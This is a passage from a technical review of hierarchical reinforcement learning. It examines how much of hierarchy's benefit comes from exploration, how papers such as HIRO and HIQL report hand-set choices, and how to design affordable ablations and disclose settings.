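| WebShop, 7 billion | 68.7% | 75.2% | 83.3% |

The gain on WebShop with the smaller model is within the variation between seeds, but the other gains look solid. HiPER and the baselines used different prompts, so the main table can't separate the effect of the template from that of the credit assignment. Peng and colleagues also trained PPO, GiGPO and a third method on ALFWorld with HiPER's template, changing nothing else, which is a better test of the credit assignment than the main table.

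### Subgoals that nobody described

The best evidence that subgoals can emerge without a description comes from a Google team. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, studied models that learn, as language models do, by predicting the next item in a sequence. Here the items are an agent's actions as it visits coloured squares in a set order, either on a grid or with the simulated ant. The method has three stages:

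1. A base model learns to predict the actions of expert agents from recordings that contain no rewards or subgoal labels. The team then freezes it.
2. A second network, the metacontroller, learns to adjust the base model's internal activations so that it predicts the recorded actions better. It does this through a code z, which it updates by zₜ = βₜ·z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)·zₜ₋₁, where z̃ is a newly proposed code. When β is near 0 the old code stays in place, and when β is near 1 a new one takes over.
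3. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to choose the codes. The only reward is 1 for visiting the whole sequence of squares in the correct order.

β jumped to about 1 almost exactly when the expert moved on to another subgoal, even though nothing in the training objective specifies how long a code should last. Each code came to mean something like "go to blue", and it worked wherever the blue square was.

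The final test used sequences of subgoals that were longer than any in the recordings and contained only transitions between subgoals that had not occurred there. The frozen model produced a correct sequence by chance about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning that chose codes instead of single actions reached a high success rate on both the grid and the ant, while no baseline learned the task within a million episodes. The results summarise 30 runs per method.

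With this approach, designers no longer have to specify a goal space, a distance to a subgoal, a subgoal interval, the number of options or an intrinsic reward by hand. These results suggest that a learned hierarchy does not always need a person to supply its subgoals.

Kobayashi and colleagues still chose by hand where in the base model the metacontroller acts, how large β must be to count as a switch, and the weight α of a penalty on the information in the codes. In their tests, acting near the middle of the model worked best, and a wide range of α gave the right switching times. The base model had to be frozen. When it trained together with the metacontroller, most values of α produced a single switch at the beginning, much like an option-critic agent that uses one option for the whole episode.

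The recordings may be the most important design choice. Kobayashi and colleagues built every task from a small set of subgoals and recorded experts who pursued them one after another. On the grid, the eight colours always came in the same four pairs, so an expert that visited colour 0 went to colour 1 next. The metacontroller therefore had to discover units that were already built into the recordings. They also assumed that each new code is independent of earlier ones, which they note suits their tasks. Recordings of people at work, or text on the internet, may not divide so neatly. They call for caution because the setting was controlled, and they leave large language models to future work.

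### Writing the specification as a prompt

A prompt is much easier to read than a learned encoder or a goal range in an appendix. MaestroMotif's Discoverer prompt tells the model to "categorically refuse going up and down dungeon levels", and anyone who knows the game can see what the designers wanted. The shared prompt also tells the model to reject anything that angers the player's god, for example by causing it to "thunder or boom out". This instruction seems to correct a problem in an earlier version, though the paper doesn't give its history. If so, the designers were revising sentences much as others revise reward formulas.

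Generated programs are readable too, and reading them can reveal mistakes. For the task that includes a meal in the Mines, the program printed in the paper records the food as eaten as soon as it selects the Discoverer, without checking whether the agent was hungry or ate anything. MaestroMotif succeeded in 7.9% of attempts at this task, and it is unclear how much this mistake contributed to the failures.

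Once MaestroMotif has trained its skills, writing a new plan for using them costs little. A program for choosing skills took about 9,000 tokens on average, or roughly three cents at the quoted price, while agents trained separately for each task needed several days of processor time per task. However, changing a skill's description means collecting new preferences and training again.

The tests of coding models show that the same prompt can also give different results with a different model. Those tests compared sizes within one family, so they don't measure what happens when a provider replaces one version with the next. Removing player statistics changed the facts in the prompt, not the phrasing of the request. Klissarov and colleagues didn't report a test that rewords the skill descriptions while keeping their meaning, or one that uses a different model to generate preferences from the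 same descriptions. Either test would require new rewards and newly trained skills, so it would take much more work than editing a description.

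## How much of the gain comes from the hierarchy itself

Engineers put up with choosing goal spaces, intervals and prompts because hierarchical agents have solved tasks on which flat agents failed. HIRO usually succeeded on its push task, while a flat agent made almost no progress. But a hierarchical agent differs from a flat one in several ways. It explores differently, learns from rewards summed over many steps, and often uses subgoals in coordinates that a person picked. If one of these differences accounts for the gain, a flat agent with the same feature could perhaps do as well.

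### Baselines in the HIRO paper

HIRO's reputation rests partly on a 2018 comparison with other methods, most of which were modified for the tests. FuN had no official code available, so Nachum and colleagues built three of its components into HIRO: the direction reward, the learned goal space and the rule for training the higher level. They tested each one separately, then all three together as an approximation of FuN. They left out its fourth component, a special recurrent network, because the ant can already observe everything it needs. They also modified two other methods because, they said, such methods often include design choices specific to one problem. They left the option-critic out of the results after their versions of it failed.

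They disclosed all of this, and the ranking may well be right, since FuN also failed in Li and colleagues' later ant-maze test. Still, the 2018 results show little about how well a carefully tuned competing method could perform.

The claim about flat agents was weaker. In the submitted version, Nachum and colleagues called the tasks unsolvable by non-hierarchical methods. One reviewer replied that this was untrue in general and suggested limiting the claim to the methods and number of steps they had tested. The published version says "existing" non-hierarchical methods, which is still broad given that they tested only one plain flat agent and one flat exploration method. The same reviewer questioned HIRO's lead over the direction-reward variant on Ant Gather, where HIRO scored 3.02 ± 1.49 and the variant scored 0.85 ± 1.17.

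### Training and exploration, tested separately

A year later, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to find out where the gain came from. They used four tasks with the simulated ant. AntMaze and AntPush are versions of HIRO's maze and push tasks. In AntBlock the ant pushes a small block to a target, and in AntBlockMaze it pushes the block through a maze to the target. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five random seeds.

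They considered whether a hierarchy makes training easier by requiring fewer decisions per episode and by using actions whose value is easier to learn. The value of "two units north" may be easier to learn than that of a set of joint torques. The same two features could instead help exploration. Choosing random places to go probably leads to more interesting experience than choosing random torques, and an agent that keeps to each choice for several steps gets further. Suppose an agent on a line takes 500 steps of one unit each. If it picks a random direction at every step, its typical distance from the start is √500, or about 22 units. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, the typical distance is 10 × √50, or about 71 units.

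The first experiment split HIRO's subgoal interval, normally 10 steps, into two settings. The training interval is the number of steps covered by each of the higher level's training records, and the exploration interval is the number of steps the agent pursues a subgoal while it collects experience. Any training interval above one step was enough. Longer exploration intervals tended to help on three of the tasks, but even an agent that changed its subgoal at every step made some progress, unlike the flat agents.

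In the second experiment, a flat agent trained alongside HIRO, drawing 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's, a ratio the team had tuned. Some versions also used multi-step rewards, updating the agent's estimates from the sum of the next few rewards instead of from one reward at a time. With three-step rewards, this agent did about as well as HIRO on every task except AntMaze, where it was slightly worse. Multi-step rewards without HIRO's experience were not enough. A single policy that outputs torques can therefore learn these tasks once it has seen useful experience.

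The third experiment removed the hierarchical agent altogether and tried two other ways of exploring:

- **Explore & Exploit** trains one policy on the environment reward and another to reach randomly drawn goals. At regular intervals the program picks which of them acts next, choosing the goal-reaching policy 20% of the time.
- **Switching Ensemble** trains five policies on the environment reward and picks one of them at random at regular intervals. It has no goals.

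Neither method has a policy that directs another, and both use three-step rewards. The table follows the team's own reading of its charts.

| Task | Longer exploration interval in HIRO | Flat agent with HIRO's experience | Explore & Exploit | Switching Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | No effect | Slightly worse than HIRO | Similar to HIRO | Similar to HIRO |
| AntPush | Tends to help | Similar | Similar | Worse |
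| AntBlock | Tends to help | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| AntBlockMaze | Tends to help | Similar | Worse | Similar |

Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit on these tasks comes from better exploration. Several different kinds of experiments support this well, with consistent results. But each of the two simpler methods fell short on one task, so neither could fully replace HIRO. Both methods also keep several policies, and an appendix shows that merging the separate networks into one network with several outputs consistently lowered performance, most of all for HIRO and Explore & Exploit.

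The team also notes that it tested a limited set of designs, and that hierarchy may still help an agent transfer what it has learned to new tasks. The experiments did not test transfer.

More recent support for the exploration account comes from NetHack, the dungeon game also used to test MaestroMotif. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) start with a set of predefined reward functions. The higher level gives each one a weight instead of picking one at a time, so the resulting behaviour can partly serve several. The researchers found that the benefit came from increased exploration and not from long-term reasoning, which they acknowledge may go against conventional wisdom. Exploration in this system depends on hand specification, because the higher level can only mix rewards that somebody has already defined.

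### What the ant experiments can show about hand specification

All the goal-conditioned agents in the 2019 study, including Explore & Exploit's goal-reaching policy, used goals in the ant's relative x and y coordinates. When Explore & Exploit matches HIRO, the result suggests that these tasks don't require a higher level that learns to set subgoals. The comparison can't show how much the coordinates help either agent, because both use them.

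To separate the two, the team would have needed to run both agents with a less convenient goal space. For HIRO, part of the answer comes from another team, which gave all fifteen positional readings equal weight and found that the agent reached only the nearest target in the ant maze. Explore & Exploit might well fail in the same way, because its goal-reaching policy would practice matching random poses and supply much less of the travel that makes its experience useful.

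Nachum and colleagues say they fixed the coordinates only to control the analysis, and that hierarchical agents can do well on these tasks "without this prior knowledge". They cite their 2018 work on learned goal representations, but that evidence covers only hierarchical agents. The 2019 study does not test Explore & Exploit with a learned goal space.

Switching Ensemble is better evidence on this point because it has no goal space, so x,y goals can't explain why it kept up with HIRO on three of the four tasks. It does benefit from the environment reward, since HIRO's maze and push tasks reward closeness to the target in x and y at every step. If the reward came only at the target, its five policies might have nothing to learn from for a long time.

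The ensemble also casts some doubt on the 2018 explanation for the option-critic's failure, which was mainly the lack of an intrinsic reward. Its five policies had no intrinsic reward either, and they learned to walk in the 2019 study. That study also includes a working options agent in the same code base as HIRO, with five options trained on the environment reward. This agent uses fixed intervals and three-step rewards, among other differences from the original option-critic, so the earlier failure may have had more to do with the implementation than with the missing intrinsic reward.

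The methods without a hierarchy still require settings to be chosen by hand. For Explore & Exploit, the team chose the goal space, the spread of the random goals (a standard deviation of 5), how quickly those goals drift, the 20% share and the time between switches. Switching Ensemble needs fewer choices, mainly the number of policies and the switching time, which correspond closely to the number of options and the subgoal interval in a hierarchy. Switching at every step was almost always worse than switching less often, so the interval matters even without a higher level.

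### Options in a four-room grid

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) had raised similar doubts about options a decade earlier in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent starts in the upper left room of a four-room grid with 104 squares and earns a reward only at a goal in the lower right room. Its options lead to the doorways, the subgoals most people would pick. The team supplied these subgoals by hand to give options the best chance.

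Jong and colleagues first questioned how researchers had been testing new methods for discovering options. Researchers typically learned each option's policy through experience replay, which reuses stored steps for extra updates, and then compared the result with an agent that had neither options nor replay. Jong and colleagues instead compared two agents that both used replay. After 20 episodes, one used it to learn four doorway options, while the other, without options, replayed its stored steps four times, which gave it the same number of updates. Averaged over 50 runs, both improved by the same amount, so replay alone could explain the gain.

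In the next experiment, agents started with finished, optimal options, so they did not have to learn any. An agent that could use these options everywhere from the start learned more slowly than one with no options. Before it first finds the goal, the agent acts at random, and every time it chooses an option it ends up at a doorway at least five steps from the goal. It chooses among four ordinary moves and four options, so it has only about a 3% chance of making five ordinary moves in a row, and those moves must also go in the right direction.

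Options helped two agents. One received them only after 20 episodes, when it already had some idea of where the goal was. The other had them from the start but couldn't use them in the room with the goal, so the designer had to know which room that was. Another agent, which had to use options outside the goal's room and only ordinary moves inside it, also learned very quickly. It had to learn about little more than the doorways and the 24 squares in and around the goal's room, instead of all 104 squares.

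This makes automatic discovery look difficult. The options saved the agent from exploring three empty rooms thoroughly, but an agent would have to explore those rooms to discover that they were empty. Jong and colleagues suggest that options may help if they carry over from past experience. For example, an agent that has searched several empty rooms might learn to walk straight through the next one.

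These findings come from a small grid and simple learning rules. Almost every current system uses experience replay, including the flat agents in HIRO's comparisons, so gains from replay are now rarely mistaken for gains from hierarchy. Options still affect exploration, however, and can either help or hurt it.

### Learning from recordings, where exploration can't help

HIQL outperformed flat agents when learning from a fixed set of recordings. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) points out that the usual explanations for the benefits of hierarchy don't apply to this result. HIQL doesn't explore during training, so better exploration can't explain its lead, and it learns its values one step at a time, so multi-step rewards can't either.

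The first experiment tested the original explanation for HIQL's success, that subgoals give a clearer learning signal. A flat policy was trained with each action rated by its progress towards a subgoal from a higher level. In a large ant maze, this policy succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with 16% for an ordinary flat agent and 90% for HIQL. The clearer signal seems to explain about half of the gap between the ordinary flat agent and HIQL.

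They attribute much of the rest to the nearby goals on which HIQL's lower level trains. The recorded agent soon reached these goals, so its actions are usually good ones for getting there. For a distant goal, good examples are much rarer. Their own method, SAW, tries to give a flat policy the same advantage:

1. Learn a value function from the recordings.
2. Train a temporary policy to reach nearby goals.
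3. Train the final policy, which sees only the distant goal, to act as the temporary policy would if it were heading for a state a little later in the same recording. The more that state improves the value for the distant goal, the more the example counts.

After training, only the final policy runs. No higher level has to generate subgoals, so nobody has to design a compact space to express them in. The table gives average success rates on OGBench, with eight seeds for most tasks and four for image-based tasks.

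| Task | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 91% | 90% |
| Ant, giant maze | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 49% | 46% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm with drawer, window and buttons | 38% | 63% |
| Ant, large maze, from images | 53% | 82% |
| Robot arm with one cube, from images | 89% | 88% |

SAW matches HIQL on some tasks and clearly beats it on others, including the longest maze. These results show that the agent can do without a higher level once training is over. Hierarchy probably still contributes something during training, because SAW trains one policy on nearby goals and uses it to teach another. Zhou and Kao took HIQL's scores from the original OGBench paper instead of rerunning it, so the comparison doesn't show how well HIQL could do with fresh tuning.

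How much a hierarchy appears to help can depend heavily on the flat baseline. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* compares its hierarchical method with three flat ones: imitation of the recordings, contrastive learning and one-step value learning. In Zhou and Kao's results, methods of these three kinds reached at most 3% in the humanoid's giant maze. Almost any working hierarchy would look impressive next to them, but a flat policy with better training reached 35%. Plain methods sometimes do better than more elaborate ones, however. When the ant had to cross the giant maze using images, contrastive learning reached 47%, while HIQL reached 6% and SAW 10%.

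Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, provide a wider comparison on five of OGBench's hardest tasks, with much larger sets of recordings. Their flat method, DCRL, learns the value of short stretches of a recording before longer ones. The value of reaching g from s is γ raised to the number of steps, so the values of two halves multiply:

V(s, g) = V(s, w) · V(w, g)

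where w is the midpoint. At γ = 0.99, two stretches of 25 steps each have a value of 0.78, and together they give 0.78 × 0.78, or about 0.61. A stretch of 1,024 steps needs only ten rounds of such combining. A second training objective then joins pieces of different recordings into shorter routes. SHARSA in the table is a hierarchical method from 2025.

| Task | Flat, one-step | Flat, multi-step | DCRL (flat) | HIQL | SHARSA |
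|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3% | 78% | 93% | 25% | 42% |
| Puzzle, 4×5 | 19% | 92% | 100% | 12% | 90% |
| Puzzle, 4×6 | 13% | 53% | 87% | 4% | 55% |
| Four cubes | 20% | 21% | 37% | 62% | 74% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| Average | 11% | 49% | 64% | 21% | 55% |

The first two columns support part of the 2019 study in a new setting. In the humanoid maze, multi-step rewards raised an ordinary flat agent from 3% to 78%, well above both hierarchical methods. Someone who compared SHARSA only with the one-step agent would credit the hierarchy with the gain, even though multi-step rewards are a much simpler change and produce a larger one.

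On the cube tasks, by contrast, multi-step rewards made no real difference. Both hierarchical methods beat DCRL on four cubes, and SHARSA also beat it on eight. Jeon and Lee note that these tasks are shorter than the humanoid maze, so length alone can't explain why hierarchy helps. They leave open when it remains useful. Moving several cubes may break up more naturally into separate jobs than walking does, but their comparison doesn't test this. On CALVIN, another robot-arm benchmark, however, DCRL completed four subtasks in a row in 8% of attempts, compared with 3% for the best hierarchical method and 0% for every other flat method.

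DCRL also has a hand-set interval. Its second objective carries values back n steps at a time, and the team sets n separately for each task. In tests on two tasks with n between 1 and 100, DCRL outperformed the flat baselines only when n was 25 or more. An engineer who replaces HIQL with DCRL therefore has to choose n instead of how far ahead a subgoal should lie.

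## What papers report and which choices they test

Jeon and Lee reported the values of n they used for DCRL and the results at other values, which gives engineers who adopt the method some guidance. For many hand-set choices in hierarchical agents, papers give a value but test no alternative, or leave the value out. The tables below draw on ten papers from 2018 to 2026, three of them from 2026. The papers were hand-picked and include many ant mazes and well-known methods, so the tables can't show how common a practice is in the field.

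### Where four papers state their settings

The first table covers four papers on goal-conditioned agents. None of these agents uses options, so the table has no column for the number of options.

| Paper | Goal space | Ranges | Subgoal interval | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO, Nachum and colleagues (2018) | Main text | Appendix; joint limits only in the robot's model file | No number | Main text; scale in the appendix |
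| Learned representation, Nachum and colleagues (2018) | Main text; number of dimensions in the appendix | Appendix | No number | Main text; distance function in the appendix |
| HIGL, Kim and colleagues (2021) | Main text, for each task | Not in the main text | No number in the main text | Main text |
| HESS, Li and colleagues (2021) | Main text | Appendix | Main text | Main text |

All four papers describe the goal space and the reward in the main text. The missing details are mostly numbers. The HIRO paper calls the subgoal interval c and never gives its value. Its appendix gives two other intervals, both 10 steps: how often the higher level trains, and how often a rival method, SNN4HRL, picks a new skill. Readers could confirm that HIRO's subgoal interval was also 10 only from the 2019 study of why hierarchies work.

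Kim and colleagues use k for both the subgoal interval and the number of steps within which two states count as close. When they vary k in an ablation, they describe it as the limit on closeness. The main text doesn't make clear whether the subgoal interval also changed.

The HIRO paper omits one of the method's settings. It describes the lower level as observing the state and the subgoal, but Nachum and colleagues, in listing how their later method differs from HIRO, mention that HIRO set the ant's x and y coordinates to zero in the lower level's input. Hiding the coordinates is sensible because it forces the ant to learn a way of walking that works anywhere in the maze. But it is still a hand specification, because it encodes the knowledge that walking shouldn't depend on location.

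The omission also affects how readers understand one of HIRO's ablations, in which training the lower level in advance and then freezing it hurt performance on the harder tasks. Nachum and colleagues explained that these tasks need different low-level behaviour at different stages, which the lower level can learn as it encounters new parts of the environment. Without x and y, the lower level has to infer the stage from other inputs, such as the subgoal or its height, but a reader would naturally assume that it is given its position.

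Code can fill some of these gaps. The README for both 2018 papers, reproduced on the code-analysis service Code Climate, refers readers to configuration files for most of the remaining hyperparameters. The theorem in the second paper requires two extra terms in the lower level's reward and a change in discounting, but the README shows that the released code leaves out both the terms and the change. Running the code therefore trains the lower level on a different intrinsic reward from the paper's, although the README suggests that this should matter little for performance. The code also needs version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and doesn't support version 2, so the experiments will get harder to run as the software ages, though the configuration files will stay readable.

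Papers can differ in how they describe a hand-set choice as well as in where they report it. The HIRO paper calls the fifteen positional readings a "generic and broadly applicable choice of goal space". An appendix to the later paper, by the same four researchers, calls them "a type of oracle". The first description is defensible because the readings need no knowledge of a particular maze, and the second because they leave out the velocities. A list of the variables and their ranges would let readers judge.

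Later accounts can also omit design choices that a paper reports only in its appendix. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* summarises HIRO as a method that doesn't abstract the state when its two levels communicate. This matches HIRO's main text, and HIRO has no learned encoder. But the summary leaves out that HIRO's goals exclude velocities and that the goal ranges make x and y dominate the distance.

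### Which choices ten papers tested

The second table lists the hand-set choices that each team varied. It counts only the tasks used for those tests. For HIGL and HESS, the number of seeds comes from the main comparison.

| Paper | Choices tested | Tasks | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO (2018) | Form of the intrinsic reward; raw or learned goal space | 4 | 10 |
| Learned representation (2018) | Goal space: x and y, the whole observation, or one of several learned spaces | 6, some also with images | 10 |
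| HIGL (2021) | Number of landmarks, guiding distance, k | 1 | 4 |
| HESS (2021) | Subgoal interval and three constants of its own | 1 | 5 |
| HSD-3 (2021) | All 31 goal spaces | 7 | 9 |
| HIQL (2023) | Subgoal distance k | Ant mazes and two robot-arm benchmarks | 8 |
| Adaptive threshold (2024) | Starting threshold and quantile | 1 | 5 |
| OC² (2026) | Form and size of the cost for ending an option | 2 | 10 |
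| HiPER (2026) | Prompt template, by giving it to other training methods | 1 | 3 |
| S3 (2026) | Adding its charge for unpredictable subgoals | 3 | 5 |

The six papers that weren't in the first table also give many of their values. The HSD-3 paper lists its features and interval, the HIQL paper gives k for each benchmark, and Ammoura and colleagues give the number of options in OC². The *S3* paper gives the interval, but its main text doesn't give β or K. HiPER has no fixed interval or number of options to report.

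Most teams tested the parts they had added, which is understandable because a paper has to show that its contribution works. Kim and colleagues varied their landmarks but not the goal space, which they took from earlier work. Ammoura and colleagues varied the penalty for ending an option but not the number of options. As a result, an inherited setting can be reused in a series of papers without anyone testing it. Another team ran the clearest test of HIRO's ranges three years later.

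Neither of the 2018 papers gives a number for the subgoal interval, although it seemed to matter more than any other setting that Li and colleagues varied in HESS. They tested it on a single task, the image version of Ant Push, where intervals of 20 and 50 steps did better than the others they tried. They then used 50 for every task and every baseline. Some of their tasks last 500 steps and others 1,000, so the higher level makes 10 decisions per episode in some tasks and 20 in others.

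The version of a task that a team uses for its ablations also matters. HIGL's large lead over HRAC comes from a maze with a sparse reward, but Kim and colleagues ran nearly all their ablations in the same maze with a dense reward, where the agent gets feedback at every step. Different settings may matter when feedback is rare.

### Norms for reinforcement learning experiments

Researchers had worked out general standards for such experiments during the same period. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times on the same simulated robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked like they came from different algorithms. They also found that the reward scale, network size and code base could change results considerably.

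In mazes, an agent often either learns the whole route or never reaches the goal, so two equally good methods can have very different success rates by chance when each is run on only a few seeds. Suppose each method has a 50% chance of solving the maze on any given seed. With five seeds each, there is a 34% chance that their success rates differ by at least 40 percentage points. With ten seeds each, the chance is still 12%.

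Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, used 100 runs per game on a set of Atari games to show how misleading conclusions from a handful of runs can be. They recommended reporting confidence intervals instead of single averages. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, and performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each score. Profiles are particularly useful for agents that either solve a maze or fail completely, because the interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of the scores and can hide the failures.

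A reported measure of uncertainty needs a clear definition. The caption for Nachum and colleagues' main HIRO results labels the figures after the ± sign as standard errors over ten trials. One variant has a success rate of 0.56 ± 0.39 on Ant Push, but the standard error of ten numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.17, even if five are 0 and five are 1. The figures are therefore probably standard deviations, which measure the spread of individual runs and are about three times as large as the standard error of ten runs.

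This correction strengthens the evidence for HIRO's lead over the direction-reward variant on Ant Gather, which a reviewer had questioned. If the published figures are standard errors, the lead is 1.1 times its standard error and could easily be chance. If they are standard deviations, the lead is 3.6 times its standard error, which is fairly convincing.

The same results are for the best policy found in 10 million steps of training, which can inflate a score. Nachum and colleagues evaluated each agent over 50 episodes every 50,000 steps, or 200 times in total. If an agent's true success rate stayed at 50% throughout, the best of its 200 scores would be about 69% by chance alone. The effect is much smaller for an agent that learns late or succeeds almost every time. Evaluating the chosen policy again on new episodes would remove it, but the paper doesn't mention a second evaluation.

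Choosing hyperparameters creates a similar bias. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) warns against reporting a setting's score from the same runs used to select it, and against comparing a tuned method with a poorly tuned baseline. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found that the best settings can depend on the seeds used for tuning. It recommends tuning on one set of seeds, testing on another, and searching a broad range of values automatically.

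Conferences have adopted part of this advice. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. It covers the range of hyperparameters a team considered, how it chose among them, the number of runs and the computing resources. Since 2021, authors have included a checklist in the paper itself.

In 2025 and 2026, shared benchmarks have probably changed practice more than new rules have. Many recent methods that learn from recordings use OGBench, so they train on the same data, and eight seeds per task are common. Published OGBench scores also let a team compare its method with baselines without running them, which saves computation but means the baselines aren't retuned. Training language models takes a lot of computation, and Peng and colleagues used only three seeds for HiPER.

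### What the norms miss in a hierarchy

A team could follow a reporting checklist and still leave the goal space untested. Checklists cover hyperparameters, but researchers tend to present the goal space, and the variables the lower level can observe, as part of the method or the environment. In the HIRO code, for example, the README shows that the goal configurations are in the same files as the task set-up.

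Testing on new seeds can reveal that a learning rate only worked by luck on the old ones. But if a designer chose x and y coordinates because the task is a maze, they will suit that maze on every seed. Only testing on a task with different requirements can show how much that choice contributed.

Counting seeds is also harder when a hierarchy trains in stages. For their SNN4HRL baseline, Nachum and colleagues trained the lower level with five seeds, then trained two higher levels on each, and reported ten runs. Two runs that share a lower level aren't independent, because a poor set of skills hurts both. If the two levels contribute equally to the variation, these ten runs are about as informative as seven independent ones. Klissarov and colleagues used nine combinations for MaestroMotif, but these also come from only three training runs of the skills. A paper should therefore give the number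 of seeds for each level.

### Designing an ablation

The simplest experiment varies one choice at a time and keeps the others at their defaults. The results are easy to interpret and show which choices matter near the defaults. But this approach can miss settings that only work well together, and a hierarchy has several such settings.

Suppose an ant covers 0.4 units per step, and the default agent has a range of 10 units and an interval of 25 steps. The ant then has just enough time to reach the most distant subgoal. The table shows what happens to that subgoal if the designer doubles either setting or both.

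| | Interval of 25 steps | Interval of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Range of 10 units | Just within reach | Reached halfway through |
| Range of 20 units | Out of reach | Just within reach |

Varying one setting at a time misses the bottom-right cell, where both are doubled. The team would probably conclude that larger values are worse, although doubling both might work as well as the default or better. Settings that interact this directly should be tested in combination. The discount should also be tested in combination with the interval, because lengthening the interval extends the higher level's time horizon.

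Results for a goal space are much easier to interpret alongside results for an oracle goal space and a deliberately poor one, such as joint angles alone in a maze, or good variables with a useless dimension added. If the agent succeeds in 90% of attempts with the oracle goal space, 10% with the poor one and 70% with the one being tested, the tested goal space recovers three quarters of the difference. If the poor goal space instead reaches 85%, success barely depends on the goal space, so the task is a weak test of a learned one.

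The oracle can be easy to run. In the HIRO code, changing one word in the training command switches from the original goal space to the x and y coordinates alone. But the oracle's quality depends on the judgement of whoever chose its goal space. In Nachum and colleagues' block tasks, the oracle baseline uses the ant's position, although the reward depends on the block's position. A learned goal space could therefore beat this oracle without being especially good.

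Baselines need the same prior knowledge and tuning budget as the hierarchical method. If the hierarchy sets subgoals in x and y coordinates, the flat agent should get some use of those coordinates too, for example as practice goals. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the benefit of the hierarchy from the benefit of the coordinates. Unequal tuning also skews results. If the hierarchical method is tried with 20 settings that all have a true success rate of 50%, and the measurement error is 5 points, the best setting will score about 59% by chance. An equally good baseline tried with only one setting will look about 9 points worse.

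The HIRO comparison favored its baselines in some ways. SNN4HRL trained for 40 million steps in total, compared with HIRO's 10 million, and its skill training used a bonus calculated on a grid of x and y positions, so it had a spatial prior too. Nachum and colleagues also tried three batch sizes for SNN4HRL, with both dense and sparse rewards. But they ran VIME, the flat exploration method, with its default settings, and they don't report how many settings they tried for HIRO, so readers can't compare the tuning budgets.

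Finally, a team should hold out some tasks until it has fixed every setting. Li and colleagues came close to this with HESS. They swept four settings on one task and used the same values on all eight, but they don't say whether they had looked at the other seven before choosing them. The held-out tasks should also differ from the training tasks in what they require. A mirror image of the training maze tests whether the agent memorised the route, but it is a weak test of the goal space because x and y coordinates suit both mazes equally well. A task that depends on posture or on moving an object would test the goal space better.

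### What the experiments cost

Suppose a method has four hand-set choices (say the goal space, its range, the subgoal interval and the form of the intrinsic reward) with three possible values each, and every configuration is run on five tasks with ten seeds per task, or 50 runs. Varying one choice at a time requires the default configuration plus two alternatives for each choice, which is 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 configurations and 450 runs. Testing every combination requires 3⁴ = 81 configurations and 4,050 runs.

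Kim and colleagues reported that HIGL takes 13 hours to train for a million steps. At that rate, 450 runs of a million steps each would take 5,850 hours, or about eight months on a single graphics processor, and 4,050 runs would take six years. HRAC, at 6 hours per million steps, would take less than half as long. Training for 10 million steps per run, as in the HIRO experiments, would take about ten times as long.

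Several designs cost less than testing every combination:

| Design | Configurations | Runs | Hours at 13 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 9 | 450 | 5,850 |
| Every combination | 81 | 4,050 | 52,650 |
| Every combination of two values per choice | 16 | 800 | 10,400 |
| Range and interval together, the others one at a time | 13 | 650 | 8,450 |
| Balanced set of nine | 9 | 450 | 5,850 |
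| Balanced set of 27 | 27 | 1,350 | 17,550 |
| Nine configurations with three seeds, then four with ten new seeds | 9, then 4 | 335 | 4,355 |

The balanced set of nine, which statisticians call an orthogonal array, takes as many runs as varying one choice at a time. Every pair of values from two different choices appears exactly once. Each value appears in three of the nine configurations, so its average comes from 150 runs instead of 50. However, the design can't separate the effect of one choice from an interaction between two others, which is a serious weakness when the choices include the range and interval, because those probably interact. The balanced set of 27 can separate each choice's effect from such interactions, but it still can't separate all the interactions from one another.

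The last design in the table uses the least compute. Three seeds are enough to find settings that fail badly, and the team can use the remaining runs to test the default and the three most informative alternatives. Those runs use new seeds so that the selection doesn't bias the final scores. Three seeds could still miss a setting that works only half the time, so this design suits large effects better than small ones.

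For most goal-conditioned agents, the best compromise seems to be testing every combination of the two settings that probably interact and varying the rest one at a time. This takes 200 more runs than varying each setting separately and covers the combination most likely to give misleading results.

One objection is that such demands favour rich laboratories. Kim and colleagues' main comparison covered about nine versions of their tasks, with four runs for each of two methods, and took roughly 680 hours if every run lasted a million steps. The one-at-a-time design would take more than eight times as long, not counting tests of the team's own new components. If reviewers insisted on it, some university groups would have to stop publishing on simulated robots, and the field would lose some ideas as well as weak evidence.

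The objection is a good reason to let a paper's claims determine which choices it should test. A team that claims its method needs no manual goal design should test the goal space. A team that proposes a better way to reuse old experience could keep an established goal space and state its values. Teams can also run the larger experimental designs on tasks that need little compute, such as a maze with a point mass instead of an ant, and confirm only the main findings on tasks that need more. But a point mass has no posture, so tests with one can't show that a goal space ignores posture.

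A laboratory of any size can state the values with little effort. Without them, a group that wants to build on HIRO would have to search the code for the interval or guess it.

### A disclosure template

A short table in the main text could hold most of this information. The entries below are for HIRO and come from the 2018 paper unless another source is listed. A team filling in the table for its own work would also know the entries that outsiders can't recover.

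| Item | Entry for HIRO |
|---|---|
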